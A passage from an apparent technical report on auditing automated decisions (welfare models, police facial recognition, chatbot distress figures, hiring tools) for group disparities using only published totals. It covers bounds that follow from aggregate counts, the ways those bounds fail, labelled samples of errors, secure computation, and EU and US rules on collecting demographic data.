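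The choice of denominator also determines what the rate measures. London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) warns that facial recognition disproportionately affects Black and brown communities. If that is because the force puts more cameras where black people live, black people make up a larger share of the faces scanned, and the ratio in the table falls. But a black Londoner is also more likely to walk past a camera and be wrongly stopped. The rate per scan helps to judge how the system performs on the people it scans, while the rate per resident also reflects where the force puts the cameras. The census is a reasonable denominator for the rate per resident if most of the people scanned live in London.

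Both rates depend on who is on the watchlist as well as on the software's accuracy. The system raises a false alert when a passer-by resembles someone on the watchlist. If the watchlist contains many young black men, a young black man is more likely to trigger a false alert, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

More recent figures are less useful for this purpose. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports more than 170 arrests in Croydon between October 2025 and March 2026, but an arrest count doesn't give an error rate. The trial by London's rail police, which Liang reported in September 2026, had one false match in more than 500,000 scans. A group that made up a tenth of those faces had a false match rate of at most one in 50,000. With a single error, at least one of any two groups must have a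 rate of zero, so the ratio between their rates would be meaningless.

### Signs of distress among chatbot users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts these shares at about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI doesn't break down either figure by age, sex or any other group.

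If the overall rate is $t$ and a group makes up 10% of users, the group's rate is at most ten times $t$ and may be zero.

| Group's share of weekly users | Suicidal planning or intent | Psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 to 0.3% | 0 to 0.14% |
| 10% | 0 to 1.5% | 0 to 0.7% |
| 1% | 0 to 15% | 0 to 7% |

These ceilings are low enough to refute some claims. If teenagers made up 10% of users and someone claimed that 5% of them showed signs of suicidal planning each week, those teenagers alone would be 0.5% of all users, more than three times the total share OpenAI reported. But the auditor would have to find the teenage share of users elsewhere, and if it were 2%, the claim would be possible.

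The ranges don't show whether any group is at greater risk. They also depend on an estimate that OpenAI warns may change significantly as its methods improve. The conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the estimate, and OpenAI accepts some false positives to find more real cases. If the true overall rate were 0.3%, every ceiling for suicidal planning would double.

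OpenAI gives a third figure, also 0.15%, for users who may be emotionally attached to the chatbot. Because a user can have more than one of these signs, the share with at least one is between 0.15%, if the three sets of users overlap as much as possible, and 0.37%, the sum of the three figures, if they don't overlap at all. In a group that makes up a tenth of users, at most 3.7% can therefore have any of the signs.

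These figures measure how often users show distress, not the chatbot's error rate, which would be how often it responds badly to that distress. OpenAI reports that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide. Multiplying the other 9% by 0.15% wouldn't give the share of users who received a bad response, because the company chose the test cases for their difficulty and says the results don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI also estimates that bad responses in real conversations about self-harm and suicide fell by 65%, but it doesn't publish the rate before or after.

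The totals still show that at most 0.15% of weekly users both showed explicit signs of suicidal planning and received a bad response, since only 0.15% showed those signs. In a group that makes up a tenth of weekly users, the limit is 1.5%. But among the group's users who showed the signs, the share who received a bad response could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. An auditor would need that share to compare how well the chatbot treats distressed teenagers and distressed adults.

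| Report | Totals given | Totals missing | Resulting interval | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring audits | Applicants and selection rates by sex and race; usually the number of unknowns | Outcomes for the unknowns; who was suitable for the job | Men's rate 0.85 to 1.10 times women's at Phenom; 2% to 99% for Black candidates at Eightfold | Can confirm the four-fifths rule if few labels are missing; no test of errors |
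| EU moderation reports | Error indicators, by language for very large platforms; appeals and reversals | Ethnicity and nationality of the people whose posts the platform removed | 0 to 100% of appeals reversed, for a group with a tenth of them | Good for comparing languages, poor for ethnicity |
| London facial recognition | Faces scanned; false alerts by ethnicity | Ethnicity of the people scanned | Black people's rate 36 times others' if 10% of faces were black, equal if 80% were | High if someone can estimate the crowd's composition |
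| Chatbot distress figures | Share of weekly users showing each sign | Make-up of the user base; rate of bad responses | 0 to 1.5% for suicidal planning, for a group with a tenth of users | Can refute exaggerated claims; no evidence of a disparity |

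## When do the bounds give a wrong answer?

The bounds are wrong if they exclude the true rate. The range of 2% to 99% for Black candidates at Eightfold is almost useless, but it isn't wrong, because it contains the true rate. The Duncan-Davis formula can't produce wrong bounds if its inputs are correct. For that, the totals have to be exact and cover the same decisions, the groups must not overlap, and the operator must have counted every error. Published figures often break at least one of these conditions, and the resulting interval can look more impressive than a correct one because it is narrower.

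### Residents and the people judged

In the three-district example, the proof that the welfare model errs more often about group B depends on District 1, where 90% of decisions were about that group. An auditor who can't get this figure from the agency might take it from a census. But suppose group B makes up 90% of the district's residents and 80% of its claimants. The agency then made 2,000 decisions there about group A instead of 1,000, and all 1,500 errors could have been among them. The lower bound on group B's errors falls from 500 to 0. The gap across the three districts could then be anything from −3.4 to +24.2 points, so the bounds no longer prove a disparity.

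A much smaller mistake would have the same effect. The gap is certain to be positive only if group B's share of District 1 is at least 88.6%, so that certainty is lost if the auditor's figure of 90% is more than about 1.4 points too high.

Overstating a group's share makes its interval too narrow at both ends, and understating it makes the interval too wide. With two groups, any mistake makes one interval too narrow and the other too wide, because overstating one group's share understates the other's by the same amount. In South Wales, police officers use a smartphone app to check people's faces against databases. According to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, ethnic minority people were 24% of those checked in 2025, 11% of those arrested and about 7% of residents. Suppose 2% of the checks produced a wrong match.

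| Source of the composition | Highest error rate, ethnic minority people | Highest error rate, everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Residents (7%) | 28.6% | 2.2% |
| People arrested (11%) | 18.2% | 2.2% |
| People checked (24%) | 8.3% | 2.6% |

An auditor who used the census would report an upper bound on the error rate that is higher than necessary for ethnic minority people and lower than the true rate for everyone else. Using arrest records instead would barely improve the bounds, even though they seem to match the people officers stop more closely.

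The census only needs to match the operator's population in the mix of groups among people with the same proxy value. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* starts by assuming that both data sets describe the same population, then notes that this weaker condition is enough. For the welfare agency, the claimants in each district must have the same mix of groups as its residents, but District 3 could have far more residents per claim than District 1. Even the weaker condition is doubtful for benefits, since a poorer group's share of claims will usually be larger than its share of the population.

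### Errors that nobody found

Many operators learn of an error only when someone appeals. Bounds calculated from these operators' records apply only to recorded errors, and people in some groups may be less likely to appeal. Suppose everyone in one district belongs to group A and everyone in another belongs to group B. If the system makes errors at the same rate in both districts but people in group B appeal a smaller share of them, the records will show a lower error rate for group B.

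| | Group B's district | Group A's district |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 600 (6%) | 300 (3%) |
| Share that came to light on appeal | 25% | 75% |
| Errors in the published report | 150 (1.5%) | 225 (2.25%) |

Since each district contains only one group, the bounds shrink to a single value. The auditor finds that group B's error rate is 0.75 points lower than group A's, when it is actually 3 points higher.

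A count based on complaints can miss every error. Western Australia's police scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial of live facial recognition and counted nine incorrect alerts. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) reports that, according to the police commissioner, nobody had complained about them. A count of complaints would therefore have been zero, and so would the upper bound for every group. The count of nine also leaves out anyone on the watchlist whom the cameras failed to recognise, because those failures produced no alert to review. Similarly, a welfare agency that reviews only flagged claims doesn't count the fraud it fails to flag.

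The lower end of the interval does not depend on who chooses to appeal. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that successful appeals set a minimum on the number of wrong decisions. In its example, a platform removes a million posts, aims to be wrong about no more than 3% of them, and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. At least 4.7% of the removals were then wrong, unless some of the reversals were themselves mistakes or gestures of goodwill. The platform missed its target unless such reversals made up more than 36.2% of the 47,000.

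An auditor can therefore still use a group's lower bound when some errors are missing from the count, provided the recorded ones are genuine, but the upper bound may be wrong. The smallest possible gap depends on group B's lower bound and group A's upper bound, so missing errors can also invalidate a proof of disparity. In the three districts, equal error rates become possible if the agency failed to record 1,167 wrong decisions about group A, meaning it found only 72% of all errors. An auditor could publish this break-even figure beside the interval so readers can judge whether the agency is likely to have missed that many.

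If an operator does publish successful complaints by group, an auditor can allow for different rates of complaining. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, define the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of people actually harmed. If a group's share of the reports is at least $\beta$ times its share of the population, and its ratio is at most $c$ times the average, then

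$$\frac{\text{group's rate of harm}}{\text{average rate of harm}}\ge\frac{\beta}{c}.$$

For instance, if group B makes up 12% of claimants and 21% of successful appellants, $\beta$ is 1.75. If an error affecting a member of group B is at most 25% more likely than average to be recorded, the group's error rate is at least 1.4 times the average.

The result depends heavily on $c$. In the two districts above, group A had 60% of the recorded errors and half the decisions, so $\beta$ is 1.2. An auditor who assumed $c$ was 1.1 would conclude that the model made errors about group A more often than average. But the true value of $c$ was 1.8, and group A's error rate was two-thirds of the average.

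### Units and dates that don't match

The errors, decisions and group shares have to be counts of the same thing. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, said that the Metropolitan Police had scanned "over 3 million people" in a year. The force's figure was for faces, and the cameras count someone again each time that person walks past. Suppose the cameras scan 1,000 members of group B ten times each and 9,000 other people once. Group B makes up 10% of the people but 53% of the scans. A benefit system has the same problem if some people make a new claim every month.

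Operators can also choose the denominator of an error rate. The nine incorrect alerts in Western Australia were 0.00065% of the faces scanned or 3.08% of the 292 alerts, according to Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026). To bound the share of a group's alerts that were wrong, an auditor needs the group's share of all alerts. If the auditor uses the group's share of the crowd instead, say 5%, the formula gives a ceiling of 62%. That ceiling is false if the group set off only nine alerts and all of them were wrong, because the true share is then 100%.

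Combining figures from different periods causes a similar problem. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives 12 false alerts for "last year", while the force's report for the year to September 2025 gives 10, eight of them about black people. If 20% of the faces were black, an auditor who subtracted the eight from the 12 to count false alerts for everyone else would find that the rate for black people was eight times the rate for others, instead of 16 times.

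Appeals also delay the discovery of errors. Agarwal and colleagues insist that an operator count reversals by the date of the original decision. Suppose the agency instead counts the 1,500 errors in District 1 by the date it discovered them, and 500 of them were in last year's decisions. Only 1,000 were in this year's 10,000 decisions, and all of those could have been in decisions about group A.

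The operator may also have changed the model during the year. Suppose the welfare model's error rate was 5% until an update in July and 1% afterwards, with equal numbers of decisions before and after. The annual rate is 3%, which gives group B a ceiling of 25%. This is correct for the full year, but the ceiling was 41.7% for the old model and is 8.3% for the one now in use. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, note that a thorough audit can take several months and that an update in that time can change the property the auditor is measuring. They propose that the owner disclose in advance which kinds of model it might switch to, so that the auditor can work out which would leave the result unchanged. This method requires a sample of individual decisions, so an auditor with only totals should at least ask for separate figures before and after each update.

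### Rounded, hidden and noisy totals

Operators often alter totals before they publish them, to make a table easier to read or to protect people's privacy. The auditor can allow for this by working out which true totals could lie behind each published one. If the number of errors is between $E^-$ and $E^+$ and the number of decisions about group B is at least $n^-$, out of $N$ decisions in all, then group B's error rate $b$ satisfies

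$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{N-E^-}{n^-}\right)\le b\le\min\left(1,\;\frac{E^+}{n^-}\right).$$

Both ends of the interval use the smallest possible size for group B, because overstating that size makes the interval too narrow. The auditor can use the same formula when the composition is uncertain, or set $E^+$ high enough to cover undiscovered errors.

Suppose the agency reports 10,000 decisions for District 1, with an error rate of 15% and a group B share of 90%, each rounded to the nearest whole percentage. There were then between 1,450 and 1,550 errors, and between 950 and 1,050 of the decisions were about group A. At least 400 errors were therefore about group B, compared with at least 500 if the percentages were exact. If the figures for the other two districts are exact, the minimum gap falls from 1.3 percentage points to 0.5, which is still positive. If the group shares were rounded to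 the nearest 10%, the auditor could no longer prove that the gap is positive, because "90%" could mean 85%. With several districts, the auditor should have a computer search the possible totals, because changing a group's size in one district affects both the errors it could have had and the number of decisions those errors are divided by.

An operator may also suppress small counts, such as by printing an asterisk for any number below 10. Treating the asterisks as zeros makes the upper bound too low. If 40 small offices have an asterisk in place of their errors, each had between 0 and 9, so together they had between 0 and 360. The auditor can sometimes find the combined number by subtraction. If the agency reports 3,000 errors nationally and the other offices account for 2,850, the 40 offices had exactly 150 between them. Statistical agencies often hide a second, larger number to prevent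 this.

Some publishers add random noise to every count. The US Census Bureau did this to its 2020 population figures for every area smaller than a state. According to *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024), the resulting errors are 24.79% of the population in urban census blocks but only 0.31% in counties of fewer than 1,000 people. Noise distorts the smallest strata most, which complicates the usual advice to use the smallest ones available.

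Noise rarely has a fixed maximum, so the auditor has to accept some risk of a false interval. Suppose the agency adds noise with a standard deviation of 50 to both District 1's total errors and its number of decisions about group A. If the noise follows a bell curve, there is at least a 95% chance that both true counts are within 112 of the published ones. Subtracting the highest plausible number of decisions about group A (1,112) from the lowest plausible number of errors (1,388) leaves at least 276 errors about group B.

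The allowance has to grow with the number of counts. For one count, two standard deviations on each side give about 95% confidence. To have the same confidence that 1,000 counts are all within their ranges, the auditor needs about four.

### Confidence intervals for an interval

When an auditor estimates one of the totals from a survey or sample, the two ends of the interval are estimates too, and each needs a margin of error. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 decisions about group B at random and finds 90 wrong and 810 right. The records for the other 100 are lost. The estimated error rate for group B is between 9%, if all the lost decisions were right, and 19%, if all were wrong.

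The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on each side, which gives 7.2% to 21.4%. In repeated samples, an interval built this way contains the whole range of possible rates at least 95% of the time. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, pointed out that an auditor may only need to cover the true rate, which can't be close to both ends of a wide range. If the true rate is near 19%, the lower limit will almost never be too high, so the auditor can allow the whole 5% risk at the upper end. The same reasoning applies at the lower end. The margin therefore shrinks to 1.645 standard errors, which gives 7.5% to 21.0%.

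This shortcut fails when the range is very narrow. If the agency had lost only a few records, the true rate could be close to both ends, and the interval would contain it as little as 90% of the time. Imbens and Manski therefore let the margin depend on the width. If $\hat L$ and $\hat U$ are the estimated ends and $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_U$ are their standard errors, the confidence interval runs from $\hat L-C\sigma_L$ to $\hat U+C\sigma_U$, where $C$ solves

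$$\Phi\left(C+\frac{\hat U-\hat L}{\max(\sigma_L,\sigma_U)}\right)-\Phi(-C)=0.95$$

and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With 100 lost records, $C$ is 1.645. With five, and still 90 known errors, it is about 1.76, and with none it is 1.96. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that the general proof depended on an unstated assumption, roughly that the auditor can estimate the width unusually precisely when it is close to zero. Stoye offered alternatives that don't need it.

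Sampling error can also make the bounds wrong when the totals are broken down by district, because the Duncan-Davis formula takes a maximum or minimum in each one. Suppose each of 100 districts had exactly as many errors as decisions about group A, so all the errors could have been about group A. If an auditor estimates the difference between the two counts in each district from a sample, with a standard error of 20, errors will appear to outnumber decisions about group A in about half the districts. The formula counts each of these surpluses in full but replaces every shortfall with zero. This adds about eight errors per district on average, so the auditor wrongly concludes that at least 800 errors were about group B. The auditor can avoid this by first working out a plausible range for each count, then using the cautious end of each range in the formula.

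Surveys may also be least reliable for the groups that an audit is meant to protect. *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (2024) simulated the sampling in the American Community Survey, the US government's largest survey, and measured the errors in the resulting income estimates. The errors were larger for Native, Black and Asian people than for white people, and often exceeded what the survey's 90% confidence level allows.

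Bad inputs sometimes contradict each other. For example, if successful appeals imply at least 47,000 wrong removals and a sample audit puts the maximum at 40,000, at least one of those bounds is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if all the assumptions hold and the audit's maximum has a 5% chance of being too low, a contradiction occurs at most 5% of the time, however bad the moderation system is. A contradiction is therefore evidence of faulty data or a false assumption. The absence of a contradiction is only weak evidence that the inputs are sound, because the people who hear appeals and the people who carry out the audit may misread the platform's rules in the same way.

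### When the operator draws the boundaries

Merging strata widens the Duncan-Davis bounds, but they still contain the true rate. An operator who wants to avoid a finding can exploit that widening by choosing strata in which both groups are well represented. A British government table, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (Welsh)*, shows how much discretion a publisher has. One row for the port of Holyhead combines three days and ten ferry sailings, while another covers 48 minutes. The system raised no alerts on those three days, so combining them hid no errors. If it had raised a few false alerts, readers couldn't have told which sailings they came from.

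Estimates that depend on extra assumptions can change when the boundaries are redrawn. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem, which Tam Cho and Manski describe as mathematically equivalent to ecological inference. If the welfare agency merged Districts 1 and 2, the neighbourhood model's estimate of the gap would fall from 9.9 points to 2.3, even though no decision had changed. A regulator who tolerated gaps of up to five points would then pass the system.

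Contextual reinforcement can also hold for one set of district boundaries and fail for another. Under it, the gap is between 9.9 and 15.3 points with three districts, and between 2.3 and 13.6 points after the merger. If the true gap is 14.5 points, only the first range contains it.

An operator can do more damage by leaving out a stratum. If the agency called District 1 a pilot and excluded it, the bounds for the other two districts would be correct, but they would omit three-quarters of the decisions about group B. Anyone who applied those bounds to the whole system could be badly wrong.

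The operator usually controls the error count as well. If the agency finds its errors through appeals and starts granting half as many, the published total falls from 3,000 to 1,500 and group B's ceiling from 25% to 12.5%, even though the agency makes just as many mistakes. EU law doesn't rule this out in content moderation. Agarwal and colleagues note that the Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy, so a platform may calculate it as the share of removals that were not overturned on appeal. The platform does have to describe its method, so an auditor can check how it calculated the figure. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that someone other than the operator set the boundaries of each stratum and the rules for counting before the results are known.

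### People who belong to more than one group

The two-by-two table assumes that everyone belongs to exactly one group. Many people have more than one ethnicity, and if the agency counts them in each group, the group totals add up to more than the number of decisions. The bounds for one group against everyone outside it are still correct, but the groups' errors can add up to more than the total number of errors.

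Suppose 2,000 of the agency's 100,000 decisions were about people in both groups, so that group A has 90,000 decisions and group B has 12,000. Error rates of 3% for group A and 10% for group B would mean 2,700 and 1,200 errors, or 3,900 in total. The agency made only 3,000 errors, so an auditor who treated the groups as separate would reject these rates. But they are possible if 900 of the errors involved people in both groups, because the sum counts those errors twice. The auditor can avoid this mistake by using three groups: A only, B only and both.

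An interval for a group also doesn't apply to a smaller group within it. If half the decisions about group B, or 6,000, were about women, all 3,000 errors could have been among those decisions. The ceiling for women in group B would then be 50%, twice the ceiling for the whole group.

Even exact error rates by race and by sex can fail to show a disparity between subgroups defined by both. Suppose half the decisions about each racial group were about women.

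| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,140 of 44,000 (2.6%) | 1,500 of 44,000 (3.4%) | 3% |
| Group B | 360 of 6,000 (6%) | 0 of 6,000 (0%) | 3% |
| All | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The model is wrong about women in group B at twice the overall rate and is never wrong about men in that group. An auditor who saw only the last row and the last column would find no gap between the races or between the sexes.

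## What extra data would settle what the totals cannot?

The welfare agency's district totals put group B's error rate between 4.2% and 22.5%. To narrow that range much further without new assumptions, an auditor needs to know which group some of the affected people belong to. Labelling all 100,000 by group would be slow and intrusive, but a few hundred labels can be enough if the auditor picks the right people.

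### Label the errors

If the auditor knows how many decisions were about group B, the only missing number is how many of the errors were. The auditor can estimate it by drawing errors at random and finding out each person's group. With an overall error rate $e$, a group B share $s$ of the decisions and a group B share $q$ of the errors, group B's error rate is

$$b=\frac{e\,q}{s}.$$

Suppose the auditor draws 400 of the agency's 3,000 errors and finds that 220 of them, or 55%, were about group B. Group B's error rate is then 0.03 × 0.55 ÷ 0.12, or 13.75%. The 95% margin of error on the 55% is about 4.9 points each way, which puts group B's rate between about 12.5% and 15.0%. The remaining 45% of errors give group A a rate of about 1.5%, and the gap between the two rates is 10.8 to 13.6 points.

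The sample can be small because it contains only errors. A random sample of 400 decisions would include about 12 errors. With random sampling, the auditor would have to label more than 20,000 people to get an equally precise figure for group B.

If the auditor also records the district where each error happened, the sample can show whether the model's error rates differ between groups within a district, which the totals cannot show.

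| | Errors sampled | About group B | Group B's rate | Group A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 200 | 180 | 15% | 15% |
| District 2 | 80 | 32 | 10% | 1.3% |
| District 3 | 120 | 8 | 10% | 1.4% |

With these results, the agency could no longer claim that its model treats the two groups alike in every district. The model appears to do so in District 1, but if the groups' error rates were equal in District 2, only about six of the 80 errors would have involved group B. The figure for District 3 depends on eight people, so group B's error rate there could be anywhere from about 5% to 19%.

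The margin of error doesn't cover mistakes in the groups' shares of the decisions. If nobody has recorded group B's share and the auditor estimates it by labelling 1,000 decisions at random, the 12% could easily be 10% or 14%. That alone puts group B's error rate anywhere from 11.8% to 16.5%. The sample also omits any error the agency never found. Looking for those requires rechecking a random selection of the decisions the agency counted as right.

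### When people don't answer

Suppose only 300 of the 400 people state their group, and 165 of them (55%) are in group B. An auditor who ignores the other 100 again gets an error rate of 13.75% for group B, which is right only if those 100 have the same mix of groups as the people who answered. The mix may differ if one group answers less often. If 220 of the 400 are in group B, and 60% of them answer compared with 90% of the rest, only 45% of the answers come from group B, and the auditor would put its error rate at 11.2%.

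The auditor can avoid guessing the missing people's groups by assigning them all to one group and then to the other. This puts between 165 and 265 of the 400 errors in group B, for an error rate of 10.3% to 16.6%, or about 9.3% to 17.5% after allowing for sampling error. Each percentage point of non-response widens the range by a quarter of a point, because group B's rate would be 25% if every error were about that group. If nobody answered, the range would be 0 to 25%, the same as from the agency's single overall table.

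Non-response would have to be far greater to hide which group has the higher error rate. Even if 70% of the 400 didn't answer, and 55% of those who did were in group B, at least 66 of the errors would have affected that group. That is 16.5% of the sample, more than the group's 12% share of decisions.

An auditor with a limited budget should therefore follow up on the people already sampled before sampling more. Matching their names to an official register that records race, as the tax study did with voter lists, can fill in some of the missing labels.

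### The table itself, with some noise

Some operators already hold group labels, so the simplest request to them is for the inner cells of the table. An operator worried about privacy can round the numbers or add random noise. If the agency adds noise that is within 30 of zero 95% of the time, a true count of 1,650 errors about group B gives an error rate between 13.5% and 14.0%. That is more precise than the sample of 400 and doesn't require asking anyone a new question.

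Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, compared several kinds of access that operators could give auditors. They found that totals with this kind of noise can strongly protect people's privacy and still give accurate measures of the gap between groups. Synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) did much worse, and even advanced methods of generating it systematically hid disparities. An auditor should therefore prefer a noisy table to a full set of artificial records.

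If a group had only 12 errors in 200 decisions, though, the same noise would allow any error rate from 0 to 21%. Zaccour and colleagues also point out that totals reveal less than individual records about why a disparity exists.

### False positives need base rates too

In the earlier example with 20,000 fraudulent claims, suppose a labelled sample shows that 800 of the 2,000 honest claims the model flagged were from group B. Without group B's base rate of fraud, the group's false positive rate could still be anything from 6.7% to 100%.

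A rough base rate is enough to settle most of what the totals cannot. If between 10% and 30% of group B's claims were fraudulent, the group's false positive rate was between 7.4% and 9.5%. But if the model missed 400 of the group's frauds, the same range puts the group's false negative rate anywhere from 11% to 33%.

The agency can estimate base rates by investigating a random sample of claims, including ones the model cleared, and recording each claimant's group. This costs more than labelling known errors and subjects honest people to an investigation, but it would also uncover errors that nobody had reported.

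### Finer strata

An auditor who can't get any labels can still ask for more detailed totals. Suppose the agency reports separate totals for one neighbourhood in District 2: 2,000 decisions, 1,900 of them about group B, and 200 errors. At least 100 of those errors were about group B, which raises the lower bound on the group's overall error rate from 4.2% to 5.0%. The upper bound stays at 22.5%.

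This is a small gain, and it reduces privacy because a reader who knows that someone lives in such a neighbourhood can guess that person's group.

### Calculating group rates without sharing records

Sometimes one organisation has the decisions and another has the group labels, and neither may show its records to the other. Secure multi-party computation is a set of cryptographic methods that lets them calculate a joint result anyway. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, designed a version for monitoring hiring systems, working with staff of the Spanish job site InfoJobs. It has three steps:

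1. After candidates learn the outcome of their application, an independent third party, such as a research centre or a non-profit, asks for their group. They can decline.
2. The third party turns each answer into a number and adds a random number to it. It sends the sum to the employer, keeps the negative of the random number, and deletes the original answer.
3. The employer and the third party jointly run software that combines their numbers with the hiring outcomes and releases only group totals.

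For example, suppose 1 stands for group B and 0 for anyone else, and three people's answers are 1, 0 and 1. The random numbers are 52, 17 and 88. The employer receives 53, 17 and 89, which add up to 159, while the third party keeps −52, −17 and −88, which add up to −157. Adding the two totals gives 2, the number of people in group B, though neither side can tell who they are. The real protocol is more complicated because it handles several groups and hides the hiring outcomes from the third party.

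If someone declines to answer, the third party processes a dummy value in the same way, and the software later leaves it out. The employer therefore can't tell who declined.

In tests on simulated candidates, the calculations had errors of about one part in a billion. InfoJobs staff then ran the system on 1,778,532 real applications to 8,429 job offers, which took about 46 minutes. Building the system took a data scientist about five months, with help from others. The team had more trouble helping users interpret the results and deciding how large a gap should trigger a warning.

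This is good evidence that the computation is practical at scale, but not that the whole arrangement works. The company simulated the third party itself, so it held both sets of numbers, which together reveal every answer. It also used only age and gender, which candidates had already chosen to give the site. Nobody has yet used this design to find out how many candidates would tell an outside body their ethnicity.

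The totals can also reveal a person's group. If a job has one successful applicant and the totals show that one member of group B succeeded, the employer knows that the applicant belongs to group B.

He and colleagues think that whether people withhold their group probably depends on which group they belong to. They suggest responses such as giving more weight to people who resemble those who declined to give their group, estimating the missing labels, and reporting the worst cases in both directions. They warn that the worst-case range may be too wide to act on, and leave research into why people decline to later work.

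Suppose all 100,000 of the welfare agency's claimants receive the question and 60% of each group answer, with the same response rate for wrong and right decisions. Among those who answered, the software finds 990 errors about group B. The other 1,200 errors are about people who didn't answer, and anywhere from none to all of them could be about group B, so group B's error rate is between 8.3% and 18.3%. An auditor who samples 400 errors and persuades 90% of the people affected to answer gets a narrower range, about 11.3% to 15.9%, even after allowing for sampling error.

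Secure computation is better suited to monitoring that continues for years, because the operator can recalculate the rates each month without asking the same people again. The Boston Women's Workforce Council already uses it to compare wages by gender and race without seeing any employer's confidential data, according to He and colleagues.

### Should anyone collect the labels?

Andrus and Villeneuve argue in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) that collecting more demographic data can harm the people it is supposed to help. One danger is that an organisation collects data for one purpose and then uses it for another. In 2019, for example, the US government developed a tool called PATTERN to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020 officials told the Bureau of Prisons to use it to decide who could leave prison for home confinement during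 the pandemic.

Government agencies can also obtain data that companies hold, which is a serious risk for people whose immigration status or sexuality exposes them to punishment. People who expect this may stop sharing information. After the dating app Grindr turned out to have shared users' HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer users disclosed it.

Other objections would apply even if the data never leaked. A form with two genders or six races misdescribes some people and hides differences within broad categories. A company that holds the data can also choose the definition of fairness that makes its system look best. And a fairness audit can distract people from asking whether anyone should use the system at all.

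Andrus and Villeneuve accept that secure computation and outside data-holders reduce the risk of exposure, but object that these methods don't give people control over which categories the audit uses or what the results are for. They favour data trusts, in which an independent trustee manages data that people have pooled voluntarily, and data cooperatives, which the members run themselves. They doubt that many will form unless someone compels companies to use them.

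The main reply is that refusing to collect data keeps discrimination hidden. Andrus and Villeneuve themselves cite the COVID-19 pandemic, when many US states and localities left race out of their records, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were. Bogen takes a middle position. She argues that missing data need not prevent organisations from testing a system but doesn't justify careless collection, and that they should plan the work with the communities it affects.

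A labelled sample of errors meets the privacy objections better than a general survey, because it exposes 400 people instead of 100,000. It doesn't fix poor categories and could make them worse, because a sample that small contains too few people from small subgroups to report on them separately. People whom an agency wrongly accused of fraud may also not want to tell that agency their ethnicity, so an independent body should ask them.

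Self-reported group labels are probably the most accurate, according to Andrus and Villeneuve, but many people won't provide them. Labels that staff assign by looking at someone are more complete but less accurate, though they may suit a system that reacts to appearance, such as facial recognition. Whichever method the auditor chooses, it must be the same for the errors and the composition. If police officers judge the ethnicity of people the system misidentified, and the composition comes from a census in which people described themselves, the numerator and denominator of the resulting rate describe different groups.

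### What EU law allows

The GDPR treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data and forbids organisations to process them unless a specific exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but it must be freely given. EU data protection authorities doubt that people can consent freely to an organisation that has power over them, as an employer has over a job applicant. The hiring design therefore has candidates give consent to a third party, and only after they know the outcome.

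The AI Act created another exception for detecting bias, but only for providers (roughly, the developers) of high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it with a new Article 4a, which extends the exception to deployers (the organisations that use a system) and to providers of other AI systems. A welfare agency that bought its model from a supplier could therefore qualify.

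The European Commission proposed lowering the legal test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the stricter test, as the National Law Review reported, and the final text keeps it.

Three of Article 4a's six conditions matter most to an auditor:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job effectively. The operator has to record why. A Duncan-Davis range of 4.2% to 22.5% is a good reason, because it shows what anonymous totals leave unsettled.
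- No other party may receive or access the sensitive data. The agency can't send an outside auditor the 400 labels under this exception. It can label the sample itself and report the totals, preferably with the auditor choosing the case numbers so that the agency can't pick convenient ones.
- The operator must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An audit in a later year may need a new sample.

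It is less clear whether the exception covers decisions about real people after a system goes into use. He and colleagues, writing before the text was final, concluded that it covered only the data used to train and test a system. Article 4a still refers to the AI Act's rules on those data sets, but only for providers of high-risk systems. For everyone else, it mentions cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". That wording seems broad enough to let an agency check its own live decisions, but a court could read it more narrowly.

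The article allows deployers, and providers of other AI systems, to run tests but doesn't require them to. The AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems such as hiring tools don't apply until 2 December 2027. The GDPR may also change, since EU governments agreed their position on a separate data bill in October 2026, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*.

### US rules by sector

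The United States has no single equivalent. Mortgage lenders must record and report applicants' race, but federal rules have long barred lenders from asking about it for most other loans. Many employers invite applicants to state their race and sex, and New York's hiring audits depend on those answers.

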